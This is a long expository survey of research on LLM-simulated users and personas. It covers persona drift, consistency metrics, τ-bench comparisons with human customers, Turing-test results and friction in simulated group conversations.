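Twenty participants used Aura and two ordinary assistants to learn to tell apart concepts that people often confuse. They spent 73 seconds per conversation with Aura, compared with 93 with GPT-4o and 100 with Llama 3, the model Aura builds on. None of them noticed a change of style in the middle of an answer. They rated their learning gain highest with Aura, but the difference was significant only against Llama 3, and their scores on the questions that followed were about the same with all three (89% to 90% correct).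 It isn't clear that reading faces produced the benefit, because the study didn't test swapping the adapters at random. Adapters that shorten and simplify might save time even then.

Aura changes an assistant's manner but not its character. Schuchert and Holz didn't try it, but a developer could train adapters for a character's moods in the same way, so that Petra's irritation came from the weights rather than the prompt.

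### Drift and how to measure it

Persona drift, or unplanned change, has a fairly predictable direction. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the film computer HAL 9000 and a vampire, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character about itself in half of the conversations and asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, in the rest.

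The researchers cut each conversation at ten points from start to end and asked the same test questions at each point. This let them measure the effect of length without generating a new long conversation for every question. The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all got worse as the conversations went on, and did so faster when the user wanted practical help. Answers to a personality questionnaire gradually moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no persona.

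The models could still see their persona prompts, because even the longest conversations filled less than three quarters of the text they could process at once. The finding matters for testing because simulated users mostly talk to assistants about practical tasks. However, the models in this study were giving help, and a simulated customer who asks for it may drift less. A hundred rounds is also far longer than almost any real conversation with a chatbot. An assistant can also drift from its default character, which a later section discusses.

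In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied models playing a patient in therapy, a student and a chat partner. They worried about simulated depressed patients who seemed cured after a few turns, and simulated students who let a teacher talk them into a learning style that was easier to teach. An assistant trained with these simulated people can earn a high reward without becoming a better therapist or teacher.

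They defined three measures of consistency, each using an LLM judge J that gives 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 if they aren't. The character's T messages are written as r₁ to r_T.

Prompt-to-line consistency compares each message with the persona prompt P:

C = (1/T) · Σ J(P, rₜ).

Line-to-line consistency compares each message with everything the character said before:

C = (1/(T−1)) · Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), with i < t.

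The sum starts at the second message. Because the formula takes the minimum, a new message scores 0 if it contradicts any earlier message.

Q&A consistency is less direct. The judge writes K multiple-choice questions about the persona (five in the experiments), and the character answers them at every turn:

C = (1/(TK)) · Σ Σ J(aₖ, âₜₖ).

Here aₖ is the correct answer to question k, and âₜₖ is the character's answer at turn t. This measure can detect a change of belief that is not visible in any single message.

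One of the published conversations shows why the measures can disagree. Ethan is supposed to be a sustainability coordinator at a brewery in Wisconsin. He introduces himself as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest, describes a rescue on a cliff, and then talks for three more messages about his wilderness charity. The judge found that two of the five messages contradicted his persona, so his prompt-to-line score was 0.6. But his story is consistent, so a check for contradictions between messages would find few. Overall, two of the models became less consistent with their prompts in longer conversations while their line-to-line scores rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect this happened because the messages that contradicted the personas agreed with each other.

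The main experiments used conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 60 turns, and an appendix extends this to 200 and 300 for two of the three models. Length affected the roles differently. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the patient's prompt-to-line score fell from 0.738 at 10 turns to 0.571 at 60, while the student's stayed at about 0.8 and the chat partner's rose from 0.488 to 0.714. Larger models helped only with some roles. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.974 as a chat partner but 0.639 as a patient, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.989 as a chat partner but 0.459 as a patient. It seems that a larger model can stay consistent with a persona's biography but still fail to keep portraying depression, likely in part because developers train models to be helpful and cheerful.

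Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the smaller Llama model to stay in character. They first fine-tuned it to reproduce the next line of simulated dialogues, then used reinforcement learning over whole conversations, with the judge's prompt-to-line verdict on each message as the reward. The model writes each message with the full conversation as input, so it can learn to keep the persona late in a dialogue. The table gives the average prompt-to-line scores.

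| Role | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

Fine-tuning achieved nearly all of the gain for the chat partner. Reinforcement learning helped mainly with the student and the patient, who have to resist a partner trying to change them. The trained patient still drifted slightly, from 0.953 at 10 turns to 0.877 at 60.

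These are large gains, but the same measure served as both the reward and the main test. The judge is reasonably good: it agreed with human raters on 75% to 90% of prompt-to-line verdicts, depending on the role, while pairs of human raters agreed on 71% to 75%. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked people to rate ten of the trained models' dialogues and report that the ratings supported the result. But the study didn't compare the trained patient with real patients, so it doesn't show whether training made it behave more like one.

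### How the other speaker changes a character

A model sometimes drifts from its persona by copying its conversation partner. In another of Abdulhai and colleagues' conversations, Deborah from West Virginia talks to Emilia, who keeps praising the parks of Duluth, Minnesota. By her third message, Deborah is repeating Emilia's sentence word for word and saying that she too finds solace in Duluth. This is an extreme form of people's tendency to pick up each other's words and grammar.

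Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, measured how far GPT-4o adapts its grammar to its conversational partner. They created 17 characters with different ways of speaking and had each one talk to every other one about what makes a good day. They then took grammatical structures that one character used in the second half of a conversation and checked whether the other character had used them in the first half. For comparison, they also checked for the same structures in the first half of an unrelated conversation.

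A grammatical match was more likely within the same conversation. For a structure of average frequency, the odds of a match were about 22% higher for the models (a logistic regression effect of 0.198) and 26% higher for people in 650 recorded telephone calls (0.228). The models therefore converged about as much as people do, at least in grammar. When Kandra and colleagues followed one pair of characters through 506 conversations, the two became more alike throughout, and fastest near the beginning.

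A developer who trained simulated people to keep exactly the same style would therefore remove a human trait. But GPT-4o's speakers also sometimes got stuck repeating themselves, which people rarely do, and Kandra and colleagues had to discard 12 of their first 136 conversations for this reason. The comparison covers only one model and one topic, and similar convergence in grammar doesn't mean that models adopt their partners' opinions as often as people do.

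A character's conversation partner affects more than grammar. *When Harry Meets Superman* (Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim, 2025) paired film characters with partners from their own film or another one, so Harry from *When Harry Met Sally* might talk to Sally or to Superman. It also paired invented ordinary people with each other and with film characters. An LLM judge read each eight-turn dialogue and tried to pick the speaker's biography from three similar ones, so a random guess had a 33% chance of being correct.

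When Occhipinti and colleagues tested a model they had fine-tuned on film dialogue, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when it could read the partner's biography and about 52% when it couldn't. They take this as evidence that the model fits a character's replies to the conversation partner. Some of the effect may come from simple matching, since biographies from the same film probably mention the same people and events.

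The choice of partner made a bigger difference. The judge identified 70.3% of speakers in familiar pairings and 49.6% in unfamiliar ones, while an unfamiliar topic made almost no difference (56.1% against 56.6%). Human evaluators identified fewer speakers overall but showed the same pattern, with 49.7% for familiar pairings and 37.3% for unfamiliar ones. If this holds for other models, a developer who finds Petra recognisable with Dana and Luis can't assume that she will stay recognisable with strangers.

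In the same study, the model's speakers were much easier to identify without fine-tuning, with an accuracy of about 75%, but the untuned model had largely recited their biographies. Its dialogues contained 41% of the biographies' rare words, compared with 5% for the fine-tuned model and 6% for the original film dialogues. An untuned Petra might tell everyone that she values comfort and has a budget of 600 euros, and a prompt-to-line judge would still rate her lines as consistent.

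### When a change is justified

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their training may penalise changes that make sense, since real people change their minds and adapt to a situation. One of their examples seems to show this. Henry, a construction manager, dislikes talking about his feelings and hides his frustration behind jokes. He tells his therapist that he isn't there for "therapy-nonsense". The therapist keeps asking what worries him, and in his fifth message he admits that he is afraid people will find out he isn't "as put together" as he pretends. The judge marked this message as inconsistent with his persona. A therapist would more likely call it progress, though a real person like Henry might take longer to open up.

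The prompt-to-line judge can't make this distinction because it reads each message without the conversation around it. SPASM's measure has a similar problem. It compares a character's emotions with those before the conversation, so it counts a worried client who feels better after good advice as having drifted. So a score of 1.0 on the first measure or 0 on the second is not always the right goal. Real people also contradict themselves for no good reason, and a later section covers how often this happens in meetings.

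The trip chat can show the difference. Suppose Petra's persona is a blunt woman who loves good hotels and insists on her own room. In her first four messages she argues for a spa hotel. Luis then writes that some of them couldn't afford it, and Petra replies, "Fine, the guesthouse. But I'm not sharing a room." In a second run, Luis doesn't object, but after the assistant lists some trains, Petra writes, "The guesthouse sounds like wonderful value for everyone! Shall I compare the breakfasts?"

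If the judge marks each final message as a contradiction, both runs get the same two scores. Four of Petra's five messages fit her prompt, which gives 0.8, and three of her four later messages agree with what came before, which gives 0.75. But Petra has drifted only in the second run. In the first, she has a reason to give way, and she is still blunt and still wants her own room. In the second, she gives way without a reason and now writes like an assistant. If, in a third run, Petra gave up the hotel because Dana had lost her job, that would be the information leak of script mode, not drift.

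A developer can test whether Luis's message caused the change by rerunning the chat many times from the same point, with and without the message. If Petra gives up the hotel in 70% of runs with the message and 10% without it, she is responding to Luis. If the rate is 70% either way, she is probably drifting.

It also helps to decide in advance which parts of a persona may change. The state machine of Pielage and colleagues splits the prompt into a fixed part, with facts such as the patient's name and age, and a part for the current mood. A developer could check strictly that Petra's budget and biography stay the same, and let her mood and choice of hotel vary. The developer would still need data from real people to learn how often a real person in Petra's position would have given way to Luis, because neither the split nor the rerun measures that.

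## How do simulated users differ from real users?

One way to measure how simulated users differ from real ones is to give real people the simulator's role and keep everything else the same. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They had 451 people play the customers in its 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators that talked to the same agent.

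### How τ-bench works

Of the 165 tasks, 115 take place in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each has an instruction, like Mei's, that only the simulated user can read. In the shop, seven of the agent's tools change the records, for example by cancelling an order, and eight don't. The agent usually has to find out from the customer who they are and what they want before it can use the tools.

The reward multiplies the two checks from Mei's example, one of the database and one of what the agent told her:

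r = r_action × r_output.

Each is either 0 or 1, so a single wrong record costs the agent the whole task.

The database check works only if each task has exactly one correct ending, so Yao and colleagues tested each instruction with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and rewrote it until they saw no ambiguity. If an instruction didn't mention the payment method, for example, the customer might choose a different card on each run. The people in the Carnegie Mellon study got the same instructions, so the comparison can't show what changes when customers make such decisions themselves.

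Developers still use τ-bench, which now includes telecoms tasks where the customer also has tools. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, some tasks remain unsolvable or lack a single right answer even after revisions.

### How people and simulators talked

The Carnegie Mellon team recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person read an instruction next to a chat window, played the customer until the task seemed finished, and then filled in a survey about the agent, which was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which gave 495 conversations and let the team measure how much groups of people differ.

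The clearest difference was in style. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. They used a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o.

Simulators also tended to give more information at once. In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o replied, "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and added that it couldn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight, partly because the agent at first failed to find the account. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users, gave 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Most general-purpose models were closer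 to people in this respect than in style.

With clarification, the GPT-4o simulator expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. The UserLM-8B simulator did so in only 3.0%, and used words such as "definitely" in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people.

The fourth aspect was how customers reacted when something went wrong. People more often blamed the agent, while simulators more often suggested another approach. People changed strategy in 8.4% of their messages, and GPT-4o did so in 19.1%. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking, and the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent pointed out that a booking was for a different trip. GPT-4o apologised, then asked the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway.

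### Turning the differences into a score

For each behaviour m, the researchers compared the simulator's average M with the human average H using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

A score of 100 means that the averages are equal. The formula gives 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) = 6.7 for GPT-4o's short messages and 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6 for its polite messages. It treats too much and too little alike, so a simulator that hedges twice as often as people and one that hedges half as often both get 66.7. The score for each of the four aspects is the average of its behaviours' scores.

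A simulator could differ from people in all these ways without changing how often the agent succeeds. The calibration error measures the difference in success directly. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the agent succeeded across all simulators, and calculated

calibration error = Σ (|S_b| / N) · |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|.

Here S_b is the set of tasks at level b, N is the total number of tasks, and the two p's are the agent's success rates at that level with the simulator and with people. The levels matter because errors at different levels can cancel out in the overall success rates. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy. The agent succeeds on 40% of the hard tasks with the simulator and 20% with people, and on 80% of the easy tasks with the simulator and 90% with people. The overall rates, 60% and 55%, differ by only 5 percentage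 points, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15.

The User-Sim Index combines six components:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + ratings) / 6.

The ratings component is 100 × (1 − MAE), where MAE is the average gap between a model's survey answers and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first row of the table compares people with other people.

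| Simulator | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
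| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 73.9 | 0.339 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 models and lost most of its points on style. More capable models generally weren't more realistic simulators, except within the GPT family. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, is far more capable than Gemini 2.0 Flash but scored 13 points lower. Stronger models have come out since, but these results give little reason to expect that capability alone will make simulated users behave like real ones.

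The index mostly measures how closely a simulator behaves like a person. Calibration affects it little because 100 × (1 − calibration error) lies between 78 and 92 for every simulator except GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the style scores range from 22 to 61. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, has one of the lowest index scores even though its calibration error is as small as that between groups of people. The calibration error alone is therefore a better guide than the index for developers who want to predict how often an agent will succeed.

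### Success, ratings and rewards

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The researchers describe this as an "easy mode" and think the agent benefits because simulated customers volunteer information and tolerate its mistakes.

That is plausible, but the study didn't vary one behaviour at a time, and some of the difference could come from the people. A participant who forgets part of the instructions can leave the database in the wrong state even if the agent makes no mistake. The agent did worse with all four simulators trained to imitate people or play characters than it did with real people, and the researchers similarly attribute this to the simulators' poor instruction-following. However, they used an LLM judge to filter out careless role-play, which should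 have removed the worst human lapses.

Simulated users can also rate the agent. When GPT-5.1 answered the survey for the same conversations that people had rated, it scored the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human, on a scale with only three options, and 0.83 points higher out of five for willingness to use it again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded. A developer who relied on its ratings would probably overestimate how pleasant the agent is to deal with.

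τ-bench's automatic reward doesn't measure customers' experience either. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0. They considered it unsuccessful, or only partly successful, in 33% of those that earned a 1. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.168 between the reward and their verdicts. Ratings of efficiency and other qualities were also nearly the same for both rewards.

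This disagreement doesn't show that the reward was wrong. A customer can't see the whole database, and may be happy with an agent that changed the wrong record or broke the shop's policy. An agent can also earn the full reward for correctly refusing a request, even though the customer doesn't get what they asked for. Participants marked some conversations as blocked by policy, and 81% of these earned a reward of 1. Faulty tasks probably add to the disagreement. The reward is still useful for checking whether the agent made the right changes, but developers need to measure satisfaction separately.

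### Limits of the comparison

The people in this study were acting too. Someone who is paid to return Mei's water bottle has no reason to care about the refund, so real customers may be more impatient than the participants were.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* compares simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in 374 of them, a simulator read the real exchange so far and wrote the parent's next message. In one case, it wrote "How much?" where the real parent had written "Busy". Another model then classified the real and simulated messages. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Serious interest in buying appeared in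 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones.

Even a perfect simulator would show some of this gap. It would have no way to identify which parents will eventually leave, so it would overstate the interest of those who leave and understate the interest of those who pay. But this simulator also overstated the interest of paying parents, who considered buying in 46.6% of simulated messages and 33.7% of real ones. It therefore overstated interest in general, at least for this one service.

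Another limitation of the Carnegie Mellon study is that its participants talked to only one agent. The team repeated the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent for five simulators, and the order of their index scores stayed much the same. But no people talked to that agent, so it's unclear whether they would have behaved differently with it. The participants could also see some of the agent's tool steps, which τ-bench hides from simulated users, and this may have affected their ratings. All the participants lived in the United States, and most spoke English as their first language. A later section covers differences by dialect and country.

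The behavioural measures rely on word lists and simple patterns. The word "instead" counts as a sign of a change in strategy, so a customer who wants the same suitcase "in red instead" may be recorded as reacting to an error. The researchers also counted such words in all messages, not only in those that followed a mistake, which makes the results on reactions the weakest of the four. The finding on style is better supported, since a separate model trained to detect formality classified 70% of one simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

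### Other kinds of task

The same tendencies appear outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. The users asked an assistant to help them plan a trip, choose recipes or a gift, or learn a skill. The people described themselves in a profile and were assigned a task, while each simulated user received one of 85 generated profiles.

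| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Tokens (word pieces) per message | 37 | 178 |
| Polite | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Gave only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |

Most people gave no feedback. Real users were also more likely to build up a plan step by step, whereas simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start. Both groups usually covered a plan broadly before going into detail, and both got suggestions that an LLM judge rated as useful.

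Real users also encountered more false statements from the assistant than simulated users did. Wang and colleagues think this is because people asked for specifics, such as a weather forecast or a link to a course, that the assistant didn't have. If so, tests with simulated users could miss errors because the simulated users don't ask the questions that trigger them. The comparison is imperfect because people talked to assistants from several companies, while simulated users talked only to GPT models. Participants also flagged false statements themselves, while outside annotators checked the simulated conversations. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap in politeness from 5% to nearly 100%.

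When Zhou and colleagues replayed real work sessions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, playing the user, it was too helpful in a different way. Its messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages did. One real user complained that an app was "not updating", while the simulated user told the agent which function calls to fix. In another case, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the images and another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

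### Passing as human

Language models can already pass as people, which may seem to conflict with these gaps. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges chat with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decide which was the person. Over 1,023 games, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 56% of the time. In a second experiment with 15-minute games, they picked GPT-5 59% of the time.

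A persona prompt told these models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games and Llama 38%, even though their prompt explained the test and told them to convince the judge. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%. So a model can drop its assistant-like style when a prompt describes a suitable alternative, but it doesn't reliably find one on its own. A later section covers whether better prompts, or training on human conversations, can make simulated users more realistic.

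A model also has to do different things in this test than in τ-bench. The judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, and the typical game had eight messages. The models didn't have to return a product, deal with an agent's mistakes or decide when to give up.

Winning a Turing test doesn't mean that a model behaves like the average person. Judges would pick a perfect imitation as the human half the time, but they picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, which is a measurable difference from real people. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well someone fits the judge's idea of a human. For example, some judges chose ELIZA because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

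A simulator used for testing has to match how people vary, which a judge can't check from one conversation. Suppose Petra proposes a spa hotel in the trip chat, and half of the people in Dana's position would say it's too expensive, while the other half would go quiet. A simulated Dana who always speaks up is believable in every conversation, but an assistant tested with her never encounters the silent Dana, who is harder to help. Likewise, one simulated introverted 19-year-old may convince a judge, but a thousand of them wouldn't represent a typical shop's customers.

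Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured this variation directly. They took 5,000 real chats about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests and gave feedback, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers then compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

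JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log(Q(c)/M(c)).

P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and simulated users in group c, and M(c) is their average. The result is 0 if the shares are identical. It rises when simulated users do things real users rarely do or fail to do things real users commonly do.

Two sets of real users with similar goals had a divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best general-purpose simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had divergences of 0.246 and 0.466. The same model came near the bottom of the Carnegie Mellon ranking. The tasks and measures were different, so a developer can't assume that a simulator that is relatively realistic in one setting will be relatively realistic in another.

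Matching a population isn't enough either, because individual simulated users can still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke simulated users in ten ways. For five of these, including approving faulty work and ending conversations early, they tested whether the behavioural part of the Carnegie Mellon index scored normal groups higher than broken ones. It did so only 55% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The index was designed for customer service, while the tasks here were mostly projects such as building apps, which may explain part of the failure. But averages of message length or politeness can't show what a user was supposed to want. In one unaltered replay, the real user chose to make videos about alternate history, while the simulated user chose internet mysteries and then asked for a name, logo and banner to match.

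## How do simulated group conversations differ from real ones?

Some differences between simulated and real people appear only when several of them talk to each other. In real meetings, people misunderstand each other, interrupt, dodge questions and wander off the subject. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, argue that simulations should include these behaviors about as often as real conversations do. They built a test called CoCoEval to check whether simulations do this.

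### Ten kinds of friction

CoCoEval uses 300 excerpts from recorded conversations, 50 from each of six collections. These cover product-design meetings, academic meetings, parliamentary committees, the planning commission for Washington, D.C., and two sets of debates. For each excerpt, a model receives a description of the participants, a summary of the conversation so far and the latest 30 turns. The model then writes the next 30 turns for all the participants, and the researchers compare these with the real ones. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since surpassed.

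The table shows the average number of turns, out of every 30, that an LLM judge (OpenAI's o4-mini) counted as showing each of ten behaviours. Kamoi and colleagues call the first five behaviours inconsistent and the other five uncollaborative. GPT-4.1 wrote one turn per call, first with a plain instruction to imitate human conversation and then after fine-tuning on 1,450 excerpts from real conversations.

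| Behaviour | What counts | People | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | Contradicting one's own earlier words or description | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Factual inaccuracy | Stating something false | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Misunderstanding | Misinterpreting what somebody else said | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Redundant information | Talking at length and adding little | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
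| Repetition | Needlessly restating something | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Persistent disagreement | Rejecting a point again and again despite consensus or evidence | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Interruption | Cutting somebody off | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Off topic | Straying far from the subject | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Under-answering | Evading a question | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Unclear intent | Leaving others unsure what one means | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

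With the plain prompt, six of the ten behaviours almost disappeared, but GPT-4.1 was wordier and more repetitive than people. It also disagreed more persistently, entirely because of one set of formal debates, where the judge counted 1.40 such turns for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for people. The simulated debaters kept rejecting the other side's points but never interrupted, while the real ones interrupted 1.80 times per excerpt. Kamoi and colleagues found much the same pattern in 25 two-person chats where GPT-4.1 played a chatbot's user. It was wordier and more repetitive than the real users and showed hardly any of the other eight behaviours.

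Some of the "real" conversations were partly staged. Fan, Pool and colleagues (2024) collected one set of debates for *Topic-Conversation Relevance (TCR) Dataset and Benchmarks* by inviting four people at a time to argue about a given topic on a video call. Most of the product-design meetings also follow an assigned scenario. People with a real budget or job at stake might be more evasive or stubborn.

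The transcripts probably understate the friction in human conversations too. Kamoi and colleagues had o4-mini remove fillers and unnecessary repetitions from the product-design and academic meetings. This clean-up also deleted some incomplete sentences, which are often the only sign of an interruption in a transcript. The judge found no interruptions in either collection.

### Why writing 30 turns at once removes friction

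The judge also rated each continuation from 1 to 10 for consistency and collaborativeness. The real conversations scored only 5.2 and 5.7. The table gives the simulations' ratings, with consistency first. "Guided" means the prompt listed the ten behaviours and told the model to include them about as often as they occurred earlier in the conversation.

| Simulation | 1 turn per call | 5 turns per call | 30 turns per call |
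|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain | 8.2 / 8.6 | 9.6 / 9.6 | 9.5 / 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1, guided | 1.3 / 1.3 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 9.3 / 9.4 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 5.3 / 5.7 | 6.6 / 7.2 | 6.3 / 6.7 |
| GPT-5.1, plain | 9.2 / 9.2 | 9.7 / 9.8 | 9.8 / 9.9 |
| GPT-5.1, guided | 4.6 / 4.5 | 6.5 / 6.5 | 9.3 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, plain | 9.8 / 9.9 | 9.8 / 9.9 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4, guided | 1.5 / 1.4 | 1.7 / 1.6 | not tested |

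The guided prompt had almost no effect when GPT-4.1 wrote 30 turns at once, but a very large effect when it wrote them one at a time. Kamoi and colleagues didn't test why, but the way the turns are generated suggests a possible explanation. By the judge's count, people showed about 5.5 of these behaviours in 30 turns, or one every five or six turns. To match that rate, a model that writes one turn per call would have to ignore the list most of the time. Instead, it probably puts something from the list into nearly every turn, and those odd turns become part of the history it imitates in the next call.

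A model that writes 30 turns in one call is working in script mode and can steer every line towards an ending. In GPT-4.1's version of one excerpt, a team designing a remote control settles the chip and the buttons, assigns deadlines and agrees to wrap up, despite an instruction not to finish the conversation. The real team spent about half of the corresponding 30 turns discussing whether people would have to point the device at the television. One member worried that carpets on customers' walls might absorb the signal.

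Even when the model generated one turn per call, its prompt described every participant, including their hidden agendas and beliefs about each other. It had to write any misunderstanding on purpose because it had information that the confused participant lacked. Separate agents might misunderstand each other more naturally, but the study didn't test them.

CoCoEval counts repetition within one conversation, whereas Penzo and colleagues measured repeated wording across all their simulated debates on the same topic. This difference could explain why writing turn by turn led to more repetition in CoCoEval's results but less in theirs. A developer could get a more varied collection of conversations by generating them turn by turn, even if each conversation repeats itself more.

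### The same rating for a different conversation

When the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 wrote one turn per call, it scored 5.3 and 5.7, almost the same as people. Yet in one of the product meetings it generated, the participants say "Exactly", "Yeah, that makes sense", "That's right", "Alright" and "Okay" in five consecutive turns. Real people also reply to each other with strings of short agreements, but less often than the model did.

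The fine-tuned model's ratings can match those of real conversations even when its faults differ, because a single rating combines all the faults, and an excess of one can offset a lack of another. The model repeated itself about five times as often as people did and gave redundant information about six times as often, but it showed the other eight behaviours only about half as often in total. GPT-5.1 with the guided prompt also came fairly close to the human ratings. In one of its academic meetings, the students keep assuming that the professor wants to change a certain part of the system, and the professor keeps telling them no.

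The fine-tuned model repeated itself most in academic meetings (9.00 repetitive turns, compared with 0.57 for people), a type of conversation that wasn't in its training data. Unfamiliar material can't be the whole explanation, because the model also repeated itself in the four collections it did train on (about 3.0 repetitive turns on average, compared with 0.9 for people), despite a setting that discouraged it from reusing recent words.

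### How far to trust the counts

Counting behaviours is more informative than rating a whole conversation, but the counts are less reliable. Kamoi and colleagues compared the judge with five doctoral students. The judge's overall ratings correlated with the students' at 0.55 for consistency and 0.59 for collaborativeness, at least as high as the students' agreement with each other. For the counts, the correlation ranged from 0.67 for interruptions and unclear intent to 0.04 for logical contradictions. The students' counts of misunderstandings had a correlation of only 0.001 with each other, so there is no dependable human standard for that category.

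The judge and the students also found different amounts of friction. In 1,080 turns, the students marked an average of 33 interruptions and about 10 turns with unclear intent, while the judge marked 12 interruptions and 42 turns with unclear intent. Interruptions were the most common behaviour by the students' count, so unclear intent may come first in the human column only because o4-mini marks it more often.

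The difference between people and plainly prompted models is better supported and probably real, because a judge that reports unclear intent too readily still found none in 300 continuations by GPT-4.1. Small differences in the rare categories, such as 0.27 misunderstandings versus 0.16, mean very little.

The measured human rates depend on the judge. On the same 1,080 turns, one version of GPT-5.1 found 91 repetitions where the students had found 18, and another version found no interruptions. A developer who wants a simulation to match the human rate of some behaviour needs to choose a judge and use it for both the real and simulated conversations.

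### The utopian illusion

Casual group chats show a similar smoothness. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, generated 4,400 chats using eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families. The chats had two to eight participants, or up to 32 for one small Llama model. Each participant had a social role, and they took turns in a fixed order, writing two or three sentences or staying silent. The researchers then measured five things:

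- **Roles.** When the models invented the participants, 27% to 62% were professionals, such as teachers or engineers, compared with 10% of the world's workers. Farm workers and people in elementary jobs such as cleaning make up 40% of the workforce but at most 6.4% of the invented roles.
- **Similarity.** Consecutive messages were closer in meaning than in human chats.
- **Persistence of topics.** Keywords from the first seven turns stayed more prominent for the rest of the conversation.
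- **Sentiment.** The messages were more positive.
- **Word choice.** The models used fewer words of disagreement and negation, and less informal language.

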